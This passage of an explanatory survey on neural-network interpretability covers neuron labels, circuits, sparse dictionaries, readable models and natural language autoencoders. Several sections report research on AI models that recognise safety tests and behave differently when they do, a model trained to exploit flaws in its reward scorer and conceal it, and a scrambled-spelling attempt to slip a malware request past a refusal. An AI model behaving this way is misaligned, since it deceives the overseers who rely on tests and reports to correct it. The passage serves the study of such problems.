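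The formulas also leave out 99.5% of a neuron's range by design. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the range into several bands and finds a formula for each, which covers more of the neuron's behaviour but makes the explanation longer. Other researchers have added relations between concepts, such as relative position. All of these methods depend on the labels available. As *CoSy* (2024) points out, they need images with marked regions and apply mainly to convolutional neurons. For language models, many researchers now have another language model write the labels, so the explanation again depends on an added learned module.

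A good match between a neuron and a concept also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for that concept. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore test labels by intervention as well as observation, and they doubt that single neurons are the right unit for language models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not checking their formulas in this way. Mu and Andreas did use the formulas to design inputs that changed the model's predictions, but this is weaker evidence than changing one neuron directly, because a new input alters many neurons at once.

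### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that can produce one of the network's behaviours. Researchers usually find circuits by pruning, or removing as much of the network as they can while preserving the behaviour. They often remove a component by mean ablation, which holds it at its average value over many inputs. To test a circuit, they freeze everything outside it to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and freeze only the circuit to see whether it is necessary.

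A circuit can pass both tests and still leave out a step. Suppose the three-input model ends by adding x1 to the result of its comparison (1 if x2 and x3 differ, 0 if they match) and outputs yes if the total is above 1.5. If x2 and x3 differ in 95% of inputs, the comparison averages 0.95. Freezing it at that value makes the model output yes exactly when x1 = 1, which still matches the original output on 97.5% of inputs. Freezing x1 at its average of 0.5 instead makes every output no, which cuts agreement to 52.5%. The circuit made of x1 and the final addition therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, even though it omits the comparison.

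### Training a network to have small circuits

Pruning an ordinary language model tends to leave a circuit too large to read. Many researchers blame superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage superposition during training.

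A transformer, the type of network behind language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers copy information between tokens, and layers called MLPs process each token separately. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

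They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the network to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Freezing the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, so those parts were necessary as well as sufficient for the task. Requiring a lower loss made the circuits larger in both sparse and ordinary models.

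The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
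3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

An explanation of this kind can also predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. In simplified form, two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, but two in forty give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, then found it in the unpruned model and in ordinary transformers of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original task.

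Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller and the model worse, although larger models improve this trade-off. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

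*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But one weight can play different roles in many circuits, so a list of explained weights wouldn't be enough to explain the network.

None of this explains a network already trained in the usual way. To explain such a network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. Each bridge is itself a trained component, and Gao and colleagues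 note that it amounts to a sparse autoencoder.

### Learned dictionaries and their error terms

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and the dictionary describes the network's activity at any moment as a sum of a few such patterns. Suppose two neurons have the values 3.0 and 3.2, and the dictionary contains the direction (1, 1). One feature with strength 3.1 gives (3.1, 3.1), which leaves a residual of (−0.1, 0.1). Training makes the residual small while penalising the number or strength of active features. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features to read but makes the residual larger.

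A sparse autoencoder describes activity at one point in the network. A transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer, using a few active features to predict the layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored building circuits from transcoders because an autoencoder's features usually combine many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, which makes the connections between features hard to trace.

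At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They trained them for a small model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. These are the figures for the largest dictionaries:

| Target model | Features in the dictionary | Average active features per token | Reconstruction error |
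|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Replacing all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the model found easy or got wrong, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Still, errors that seem small in a single layer add up over many layers.

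To study a particular prompt, they therefore add each layer's reconstruction error back as a separate term and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the target model. The corrected model then matches the target's output exactly on that prompt. Any dictionary, however bad, would produce this match, just as Shapley values always add up to the prediction, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. The useful information is how much of the result passes through the error terms.

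The explanation is an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs, and its connections show how much each node adds to another. One prompt introduces the "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the first letter of the acronym. Its graph contains paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initials to the output "DAG".

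### How much survives pruning

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They measure what remains with a completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than from error terms. Anything they prune counts as error. For another acronym, they pruned the same graph to four sizes:

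| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the share of influence it explains by only 4 points, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers that share by 12. A graph small enough to take in at a glance leaves over 40% of this influence unexplained, for one token of one prompt. The simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* also group similar features together and omit some that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a maths problem". Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams recover.

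Error terms matter most on unusual inputs. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware to disguise it, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

The completeness score also doesn't account for how the model computes its attention patterns. The method holds these patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why, and no error term represents the missing computation. For example, when Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had determined that 1945 was correct.

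Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features inside the target model. A feature's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how removing it would affect other features (rank correlation 0.72). One layer after a change, the corrected model and the target responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for the next step in a computation than for a long chain of steps.

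### Whether a dictionary is a second black box

Defenders of dictionaries can argue that a feature is much simpler than a network trained to write explanations. Its strength is a weighted sum of the target model's values, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. A researcher can list the inputs that activate it, or add its direction to the target model or subtract it and observe the effect. The dictionary learns from the target model's activity and not from explanations that people wrote, so it has less opportunity to learn what sounds plausible. It also leaves a measurable residual, whereas text from a language model has no such term to show how much of the computation it left out.

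Critics can reply that being able to inspect one feature doesn't make 30 million readable. People also have to infer what each feature means from examples, and they get it wrong. Even for simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented "a sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that the residual error terms are themselves black boxes, since they carry a real share of the influence and nobody has broken them down. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from a dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model.

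The most serious objection is that a dictionary can reproduce every layer accurately and still give the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network and finds preliminary signs of it in real language models. Suppose, for example, that the first layer of the three-input model compares x2 with x3 and the second combines the result with x1. A dictionary that follows these steps needs two first-layer features, one for x2 = 1 with x3 = 0 and one for the reverse, plus a second-layer feature for "x1 = 1 and x2 and x3 differ". On the input (1, 1, 0), two of these three features are active.

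A cross-layer dictionary can do the same job in one step. It can have a first-layer feature for each of the four inputs on which x2 and x3 differ, with each feature adding the right amount to both layers' outputs. This shallow dictionary also reproduces both layers exactly, and a penalty on active features favours it because it never has more than one active. But it has no step in which the comparison affects the answer. If researchers replace the comparison's result on (1, 1, 0) with "same", the target model's output changes to no, while the shallow dictionary still predicts yes.

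This suggests treating the two kinds of dictionary differently. A sparse autoencoder only re-describes values that the target model has computed, so at worst it describes them badly. A transcoder replaces the model's computation with its own, which makes it much closer to an added black box. Its graphs are best read as hypotheses to test on the target model, which is how Ameisen and colleagues say they use them.

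### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he had settled for a partial understanding that other safety methods could supplement. In December the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up on complete reverse-engineering.

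The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It listed several obstacles, among them superposition that extends across layers and the growing use of models as agents, whose long chains of reasoning and calls to other software leave far more to trace than a single prediction. Dictionaries still had a significant approximation error that showed "no signs of going away". When researchers remove one component of a network, others can compensate. This makes the test of necessity unreliable, since a part the network normally relies on may look dispensable. The team also saw no sign that networks built to be readable would become cheap enough to compete with the most capable models.

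The team also regretted how it had measured success. For much of 2024 it had tried to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what any particular error meant for someone using the dictionary. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on a few dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Dictionaries were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has learned facts about a person.

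Its main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it often detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and dictionary features worked no better. The intervention was useful even though nobody could fully explain the computation behind it.

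One commenter on the post disagreed with the team's reasoning, arguing that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use and citing Newton and Darwin. The team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing basic questions, and describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Other researchers have continued to develop dictionaries. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method for open models, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new kind of sparse autoencoder in June.

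## Building a predictor that can be read directly

The methods described so far produce a readable account of a network that has already been trained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, designers should instead build a model that people can read. Output fidelity and computational fidelity are then both perfect, because the model is its own explanation. However, the model may be less accurate on the task than a black box.

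### Why a separate explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that if a readable explanation always predicts what a black box will do, nobody needs the black box, because people could use the explanation to make the decisions. If the two sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong about the black box in those cases, which would be 10% of the time for an explanation with 90% agreement. Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

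The first half is sound. Once an exact method has reduced a network to "ripe if red and not small", the network is redundant. The second half is a little too strong, because anyone who can run the black box can check whether its output agrees with the explanation's on the case at hand.

But an explanation can agree with a model's prediction on a case and still give the wrong reason for it, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate could match such a model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a surrogate's reasons for the model's own when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear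 model that included race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

The dilemma applies only to explanations meant to predict every output. The three-input model outputs yes when x1 = 1 and x2 differs from x3. For the input (0, 1, 0), the explanation "no, because x1 = 0" is true because changing x2 or x3 would not alter the output. But it can't replace the model, because it doesn't cover inputs with x1 = 1. A separate explanation can therefore be short and true if it covers only some inputs.

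### What readable models cost in accuracy

Whether a good readable model exists for a given task is an empirical question. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences.

A list of three rules gives some evidence that a readable predictor can be as accurate as an unreadable one. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The CORELS algorithm found this list by minimising the error on the training data plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, a rule stays only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more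 than 130 factors. But COMPAS is a weak test of the claim, because Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable too if its owner published it.

Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, readable models performed as well as black boxes. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

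Rudin also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many different models often come close to the best accuracy a dataset allows, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is plausible for noisy problems such as predicting arrests, where even the best models make many mistakes. The argument is not a proof, and it gives less reason to expect an accurate simple model when outcomes follow an intricate pattern with little noise.

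Other researchers are less optimistic. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, think readable models more often perform worse than black boxes on complicated tasks. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) states that readable algorithms cannot handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

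### Turning explanations back into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, quantify both sides of this dispute. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation.

The simplest case uses partial dependence curves, each of which shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To find the value of the age curve at 40, researchers set everyone's age to 40, leave the rest of the data unchanged and average the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer subtract each curve's average from it, look up each curve's value for a given case and add these values to an overall level, which is the only number they fit.

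SHAP and LIME score the inputs of one prediction at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer plot each input's scores against its values and average the scores within about 20 bins. This produces a curve they can use in the same way.

For the three-input model, with all eight input combinations equally likely, the rebuilt predictor is 0.5 × x1, the same formula that least squares gave, with an R² of 0.33. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, no other sum of one-input curves has a lower squared error. The remaining two thirds of the variance comes from inputs acting together, which one-input curves can't show.

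For random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines trained on 13 real datasets, predictors rebuilt from SHAP reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Shuffling the values along each partial dependence curve lowered the R² for partial dependence from 0.70 to −0.65, so the score depends on what the curves contain. In a similar test, two common measures of how far an explanation concentrates on a few inputs ranked an intact explanation above a damaged one only about a third of the time.

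The next table shows how well each predictor did at the original task on the eight classification datasets. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ALE is a variant of partial dependence designed for correlated inputs.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
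| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The directly fitted additive model is a sum of one-input curves, so a person can read it as a set of graphs. It misranks 10% of pairs, while the black box misranks 8.3%. Selbæk and Hammer think this favours the black box, because its users get the extra accuracy and the SHAP curves convey almost as much about the task as the additive model does.

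The same figures also support Rudin's argument. The gap in accuracy is small even though nobody reworked the data between attempts, and a readable model that included a few pairs of inputs might narrow it further. The 0.895 measures how well the SHAP curves predict real outcomes, not how well they describe the black box. They miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in accuracy to interactions between inputs, which these explanations can't show. The extra accuracy is the reason to choose the black box, but it comes from the part of the model that users can't see.

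Neither side should rely too heavily on these averages. Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset on which the partial dependence predictor failed so badly for one model that this failure dominated the results. They also acknowledge that their score does not measure whether anyone can understand an explanation. The additive model for their spam data has 57 inputs, each with its own curve, and few people would study them all.

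### Trees that pass on the hard cases

A designer can use a readable model for some cases and a black box for others. In one of Wang and Lin's hybrid models, one set of rules picks out clear positives, a second set picks out clear negatives, and a black box decides the rest. Wang and Lin define a model's "transparency" as the share of cases that its readable part decides.

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) develops this idea with decision trees. Each endpoint of a tree gives an answer or defers the case. Training minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each question in the tree and each deferred case. Suppose 100 training cases reach an endpoint, where the best single answer is wrong on 12 and the black box is wrong on 5. If the penalty is 0.05 per deferred case, the total for deferring is 5 + (100 × 0.05)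 = 10, which is less than 12, so the endpoint defers. If the penalty is 0.1, the total is 15 and the endpoint gives its own answer.

Deferred cases go to a second tree, then perhaps a third, and the black box handles the rest. The trees tend to defer cases where the black box has memorised its training data, because memorisation makes it look more accurate there than it is. With a single tree, the black box's error on new deferred cases could be more than ten times the tree's error on the cases it handled. Heile and colleagues therefore retrain the black box at each stage on all the data, giving more weight to cases in or near the deferred region.

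The black box in the paper was XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees, though a neural network could replace it. The paper gives detailed results for 17 datasets, and the table shows test accuracy on six of them.

| Dataset | Single tree | Defer trees, at most 25% deferred | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (Heloc) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Bike rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
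| Spam | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Rl (a benchmark dataset) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

A single tree came within two points of XGBoost on 11 of the 17 datasets, which supports a moderate version of Rudin's claim. Defer trees came within one point on every dataset except Rl. With about 40% of cases deferred, they were within two points on all 25 datasets in the wider study.

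The trees are also small. One for bike rentals has two stages and 13 endpoints in total. When up to half of the cases could go to the black box, the average number of questions per case was at most 7.5 on every dataset and usually no more than 5.5.

A tree's path shows exactly how the system reached its decision, unless the tree defers. The reader then learns little more than that simple trees did worse on similar cases. So the people whose cases are hardest to decide by simple rules get no explanation, and some of them may have the most reason to ask for one.

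### Networks that point to the inputs that fix the answer

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) keeps the neural network but trains it to give a reason with every answer. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. In the three-input model, x1 = 0 is a sufficient reason for the answer at (0, 1, 0). At (1, 0, 1), where every input matters, the only sufficient reason is all three.

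Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a network that is already trained is computationally intractable in general, and Bassan and colleagues prove that even approximating its size is hard. They avoid the search by giving the network a second output, which shares its hidden layers with the prediction and scores each input between 0 and 1. Training works as follows:

1. The network makes a prediction and scores every input. Inputs that score at least 0.5 form the reason.
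2. A second pass keeps those inputs and replaces all the others.
3. Training penalises wrong predictions, a different answer on the second pass, and high scores, which keeps the reason small.

Every prediction comes with a reason, but the reason doesn't always hold. The table shows how often it held on test data, and how accuracy compared with an ordinary network's.

| Task | What happens to the other inputs | Size of the reason | How often it holds | Change in accuracy (points) |
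|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small shifts | 1.4% of pixels | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Handwritten digits | Set to black | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Small shifts | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Small shifts | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | Blanked out | 29.0% of the text | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| Film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
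| Whether one sentence follows from another | Blanked out | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The result in the first row, 1.4% of a digit image or about 11 pixels, is less impressive than it looks because the other pixels could change by at most 0.12 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, so the rest of the digit stayed visible. If no change of that size altered a network's output, even an empty set of pixels would count as a sufficient reason. Setting the other pixels to black is a more demanding test, and it made the reasons about 17 times larger. The small reasons for photographs call for the same caution, and nearly one in five of those on ImageNet still failed.

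Longer reasons are not always worth the extra reading. Anchors, an older method that searches for reasons after training, gave reasons that used only 1.1% of a film review and held 89.1% of the time when the other words varied at random. Bassan and colleagues' reasons held 95.7% of the time but used half the review. However, Anchors was much slower and timed out on a fifth of the reviews.

This design isn't readable in Rudin's sense, because a reader can't follow how the network chose the inputs, and a learned selector can leak the answer through its choice. The design's advantage over a written explanation is that a reason is a definite claim, which anyone can test by changing the other inputs and running the network again.

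### What an explanation is for

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations produced after training only approximate a black box, but deny that this makes them useless. They point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgements.

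Hatherley and colleagues' main evidence is a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of a black box. Adding heatmaps of the regions that influenced the system made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate. The heatmaps helped them follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model would respond to a changed input. Hatherley and colleagues also report less encouraging results, including cases where explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse. They suggest safeguards, such as asking doctors to make their own judgement before they see the system's.

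Much of this disagreement is about what explanations are for. Rudin thinks an explanation should describe what the model computes, so that a defendant can contest a score or an engineer can find a fault. Hatherley and colleagues think it should help a clinician decide when to rely on a system and how to justify that decision to a patient. Better decisions by doctors are good evidence that an explanation serves this second purpose but almost no evidence that it describes what the model computes, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights shows.

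Hatherley and colleagues give an example where their own approach fails. A manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of budget is a good justification, yet finding the money wouldn't change the decision. A patient or loan applicant who acted on an explanation like this would waste the effort.

Their defence also matters less when a readable model is just as accurate, because doctors could then have a faithful explanation without losing accuracy. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when such a model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. That seems a sensible minimum, since without the comparison nobody can tell whether a black box is accurate enough to justify its opacity.

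### Large trees, images and language

A model in a readable form, such as a decision tree, can still be too large to read. In a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints, each case passes through only ten tests, so a person can easily follow one decision, but an auditor looking for an unfair rule would have to check 1,024 paths. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and complains that standard algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would do. Better search can remove such unnecessary conditions, but Heile and colleagues note that single trees built to match an ensemble exactly often have far too many endpoints to read.

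*No silver bullet* (2023) adds that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that models in readable form still need explaining. Even a tiny tree can mislead. Suppose a tree for the three-input model tests x2, then x3, then x1. Its path for (0, 1, 0) is "x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x1 = 0, so no", although x1 = 0 alone is enough. The path faithfully records the computation, but a reader could easily think all three inputs mattered.

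For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow. The weighted similarities determine the prediction, so a reader can see the actual last step of the computation. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But learned layers still determine what counts as similar, and nobody can read those layers directly.

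There is less evidence for language. Wang and Lin tested their hybrids on text, and Bassan and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards. Both studied classification, where the model only has to choose a label. Weight-sparse transformers do predict code token by token, but they take a lot of compute and are still mostly unexplained. Suzuki and Wang's theoretical limit also applies directly to a model that serves as its own explanation, so if good text is as complex as they suspect, no model that writes it well can be short enough to read.

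## Letting a trained network write the explanation

Readable methods have made the least progress on language models, where researchers most often use a second network to write the explanation. Their best argument is that sentences can express things rules and heatmaps can't. For example, "the whole picture has a brown tint" explains why a model labels a sepia photograph "retro", which no set of image patches can do. A network that writes in English could also have described the neuron that detected vertical rails, for which Broden had no label. Free text can even describe something nobody was looking for. Defenders accept that the second network makes mistakes, but they argue that anyone can test its explanation by changing the input or the target model and checking whether the expected effect follows.

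### A sentence about the bird

The LSTM that Hendricks and colleagues attached to their bird classifier picks each word based on the words so far, 8,192 numbers from a late layer of the classifier, and a vector for the predicted species. Part of its training rewards it for reproducing sentences that people wrote about each photograph. The rest rewards it for sentences from which another network can predict the species, so "red eye" gets a higher reward than "brown wings" if few species have red eyes.

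The sentences did become more specific. The other network identified the species from 59% of them, compared with 22% for an ordinary captioning system. Two experienced bird watchers compared the output of five systems on 91 photographs and ranked this one best, with an average rank of 2.78. A system that saw only the species name, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, came a close second with 2.92.

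None of this tests whether the classifier used the red eye. The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not a classifier. Suppose the classifier recognises western grebes by the water around them. Its internal numbers may well contain that information, but a sentence about water would resemble few of the human sentences and would barely distinguish a grebe from other water birds, so training would make such a sentence less likely. Training would favour "red eye", which resembles the human sentences and helps distinguish the grebe, even though the classifier did not rely on it.

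Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which might cite a highly active filter in the network, from justification, which cites evidence in the picture that fits the prediction. They say they aim only for justification. One of their tests shows how strongly the species name affects the text. When they supplied the label "painted bunting" with photographs of other birds, the LSTM generated text mentioning colours that weren't in the photographs.

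### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) tie the text more closely to the target model's internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May. An NLA explains one activation, which is the list of numbers that a language model holds for one token at one layer. It uses two more copies of the same language model:

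1. The target model reads some text, and researchers record an activation, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, gets only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers.
4. Training moves the reconstructor's numbers closer to the original activation. It also rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that let the reconstructor get close.

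The score is the fraction of variance explained, which works like R². If always guessing the average activation gives an average squared error of 0.5 and using the paragraphs lowers it to 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and guesses which of its features a language model would use to predict the next words. Both copies train on these guesses. The warm-up alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned in the warm-up.

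### What NLAs have helped people find

NLAs have been most useful for problems where nobody knew what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The word "vodka" in one such message did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA's text referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". This led them to suspect the training data, where they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

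Researchers can also edit the text and test whether the model's output changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's text mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to Opus 4.6's activation, and the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

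Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rates tended to fall when researchers made the tests more realistic. A run counts if the NLA's text for any of 50 sampled tokens refers to a test, so the rates are good for comparing conditions but don't measure the strength of any suspicion.

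In the most demanding trial, an auditing game, an AI auditor had to work out the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Its training texts included material about a made-up Oxford paper that listed 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

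This is a real advantage, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Its successes are also hard to interpret, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model and so had learned about the Oxford paper too. When the verbalizer's text mentioned the paper, the information may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor can use the lead either way, but the text explains the activation only if the information came from it.

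Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the verbalizer a black box. They warn that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to part of the activation. Its explanations also contain made-up details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. They advise readers to look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

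### Whose knowledge is in the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such methods reveal anything a person couldn't get from the input alone. It studies two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, in which one language model (the verbalizer) answers questions about the activations of another (the target). In a typical task, the target is given text about a country and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

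With a Llama model, LIT was right 64% of the time on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also scored 64% when given only the original text, without activations. With a Ministral model, the text alone gave 68% and LIT 61%. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reveals how the target model works.

Li and colleagues then trained models on biographies of invented people, including their favourite foods, sports and so on. Only a model trained on these biographies could have learned the answers to questions about those people.

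| Which model had learned about the invented people | Verbalizer's accuracy across methods and questions |
|---|---|
| Target model only | 0% |
| Both models | 15–47% |
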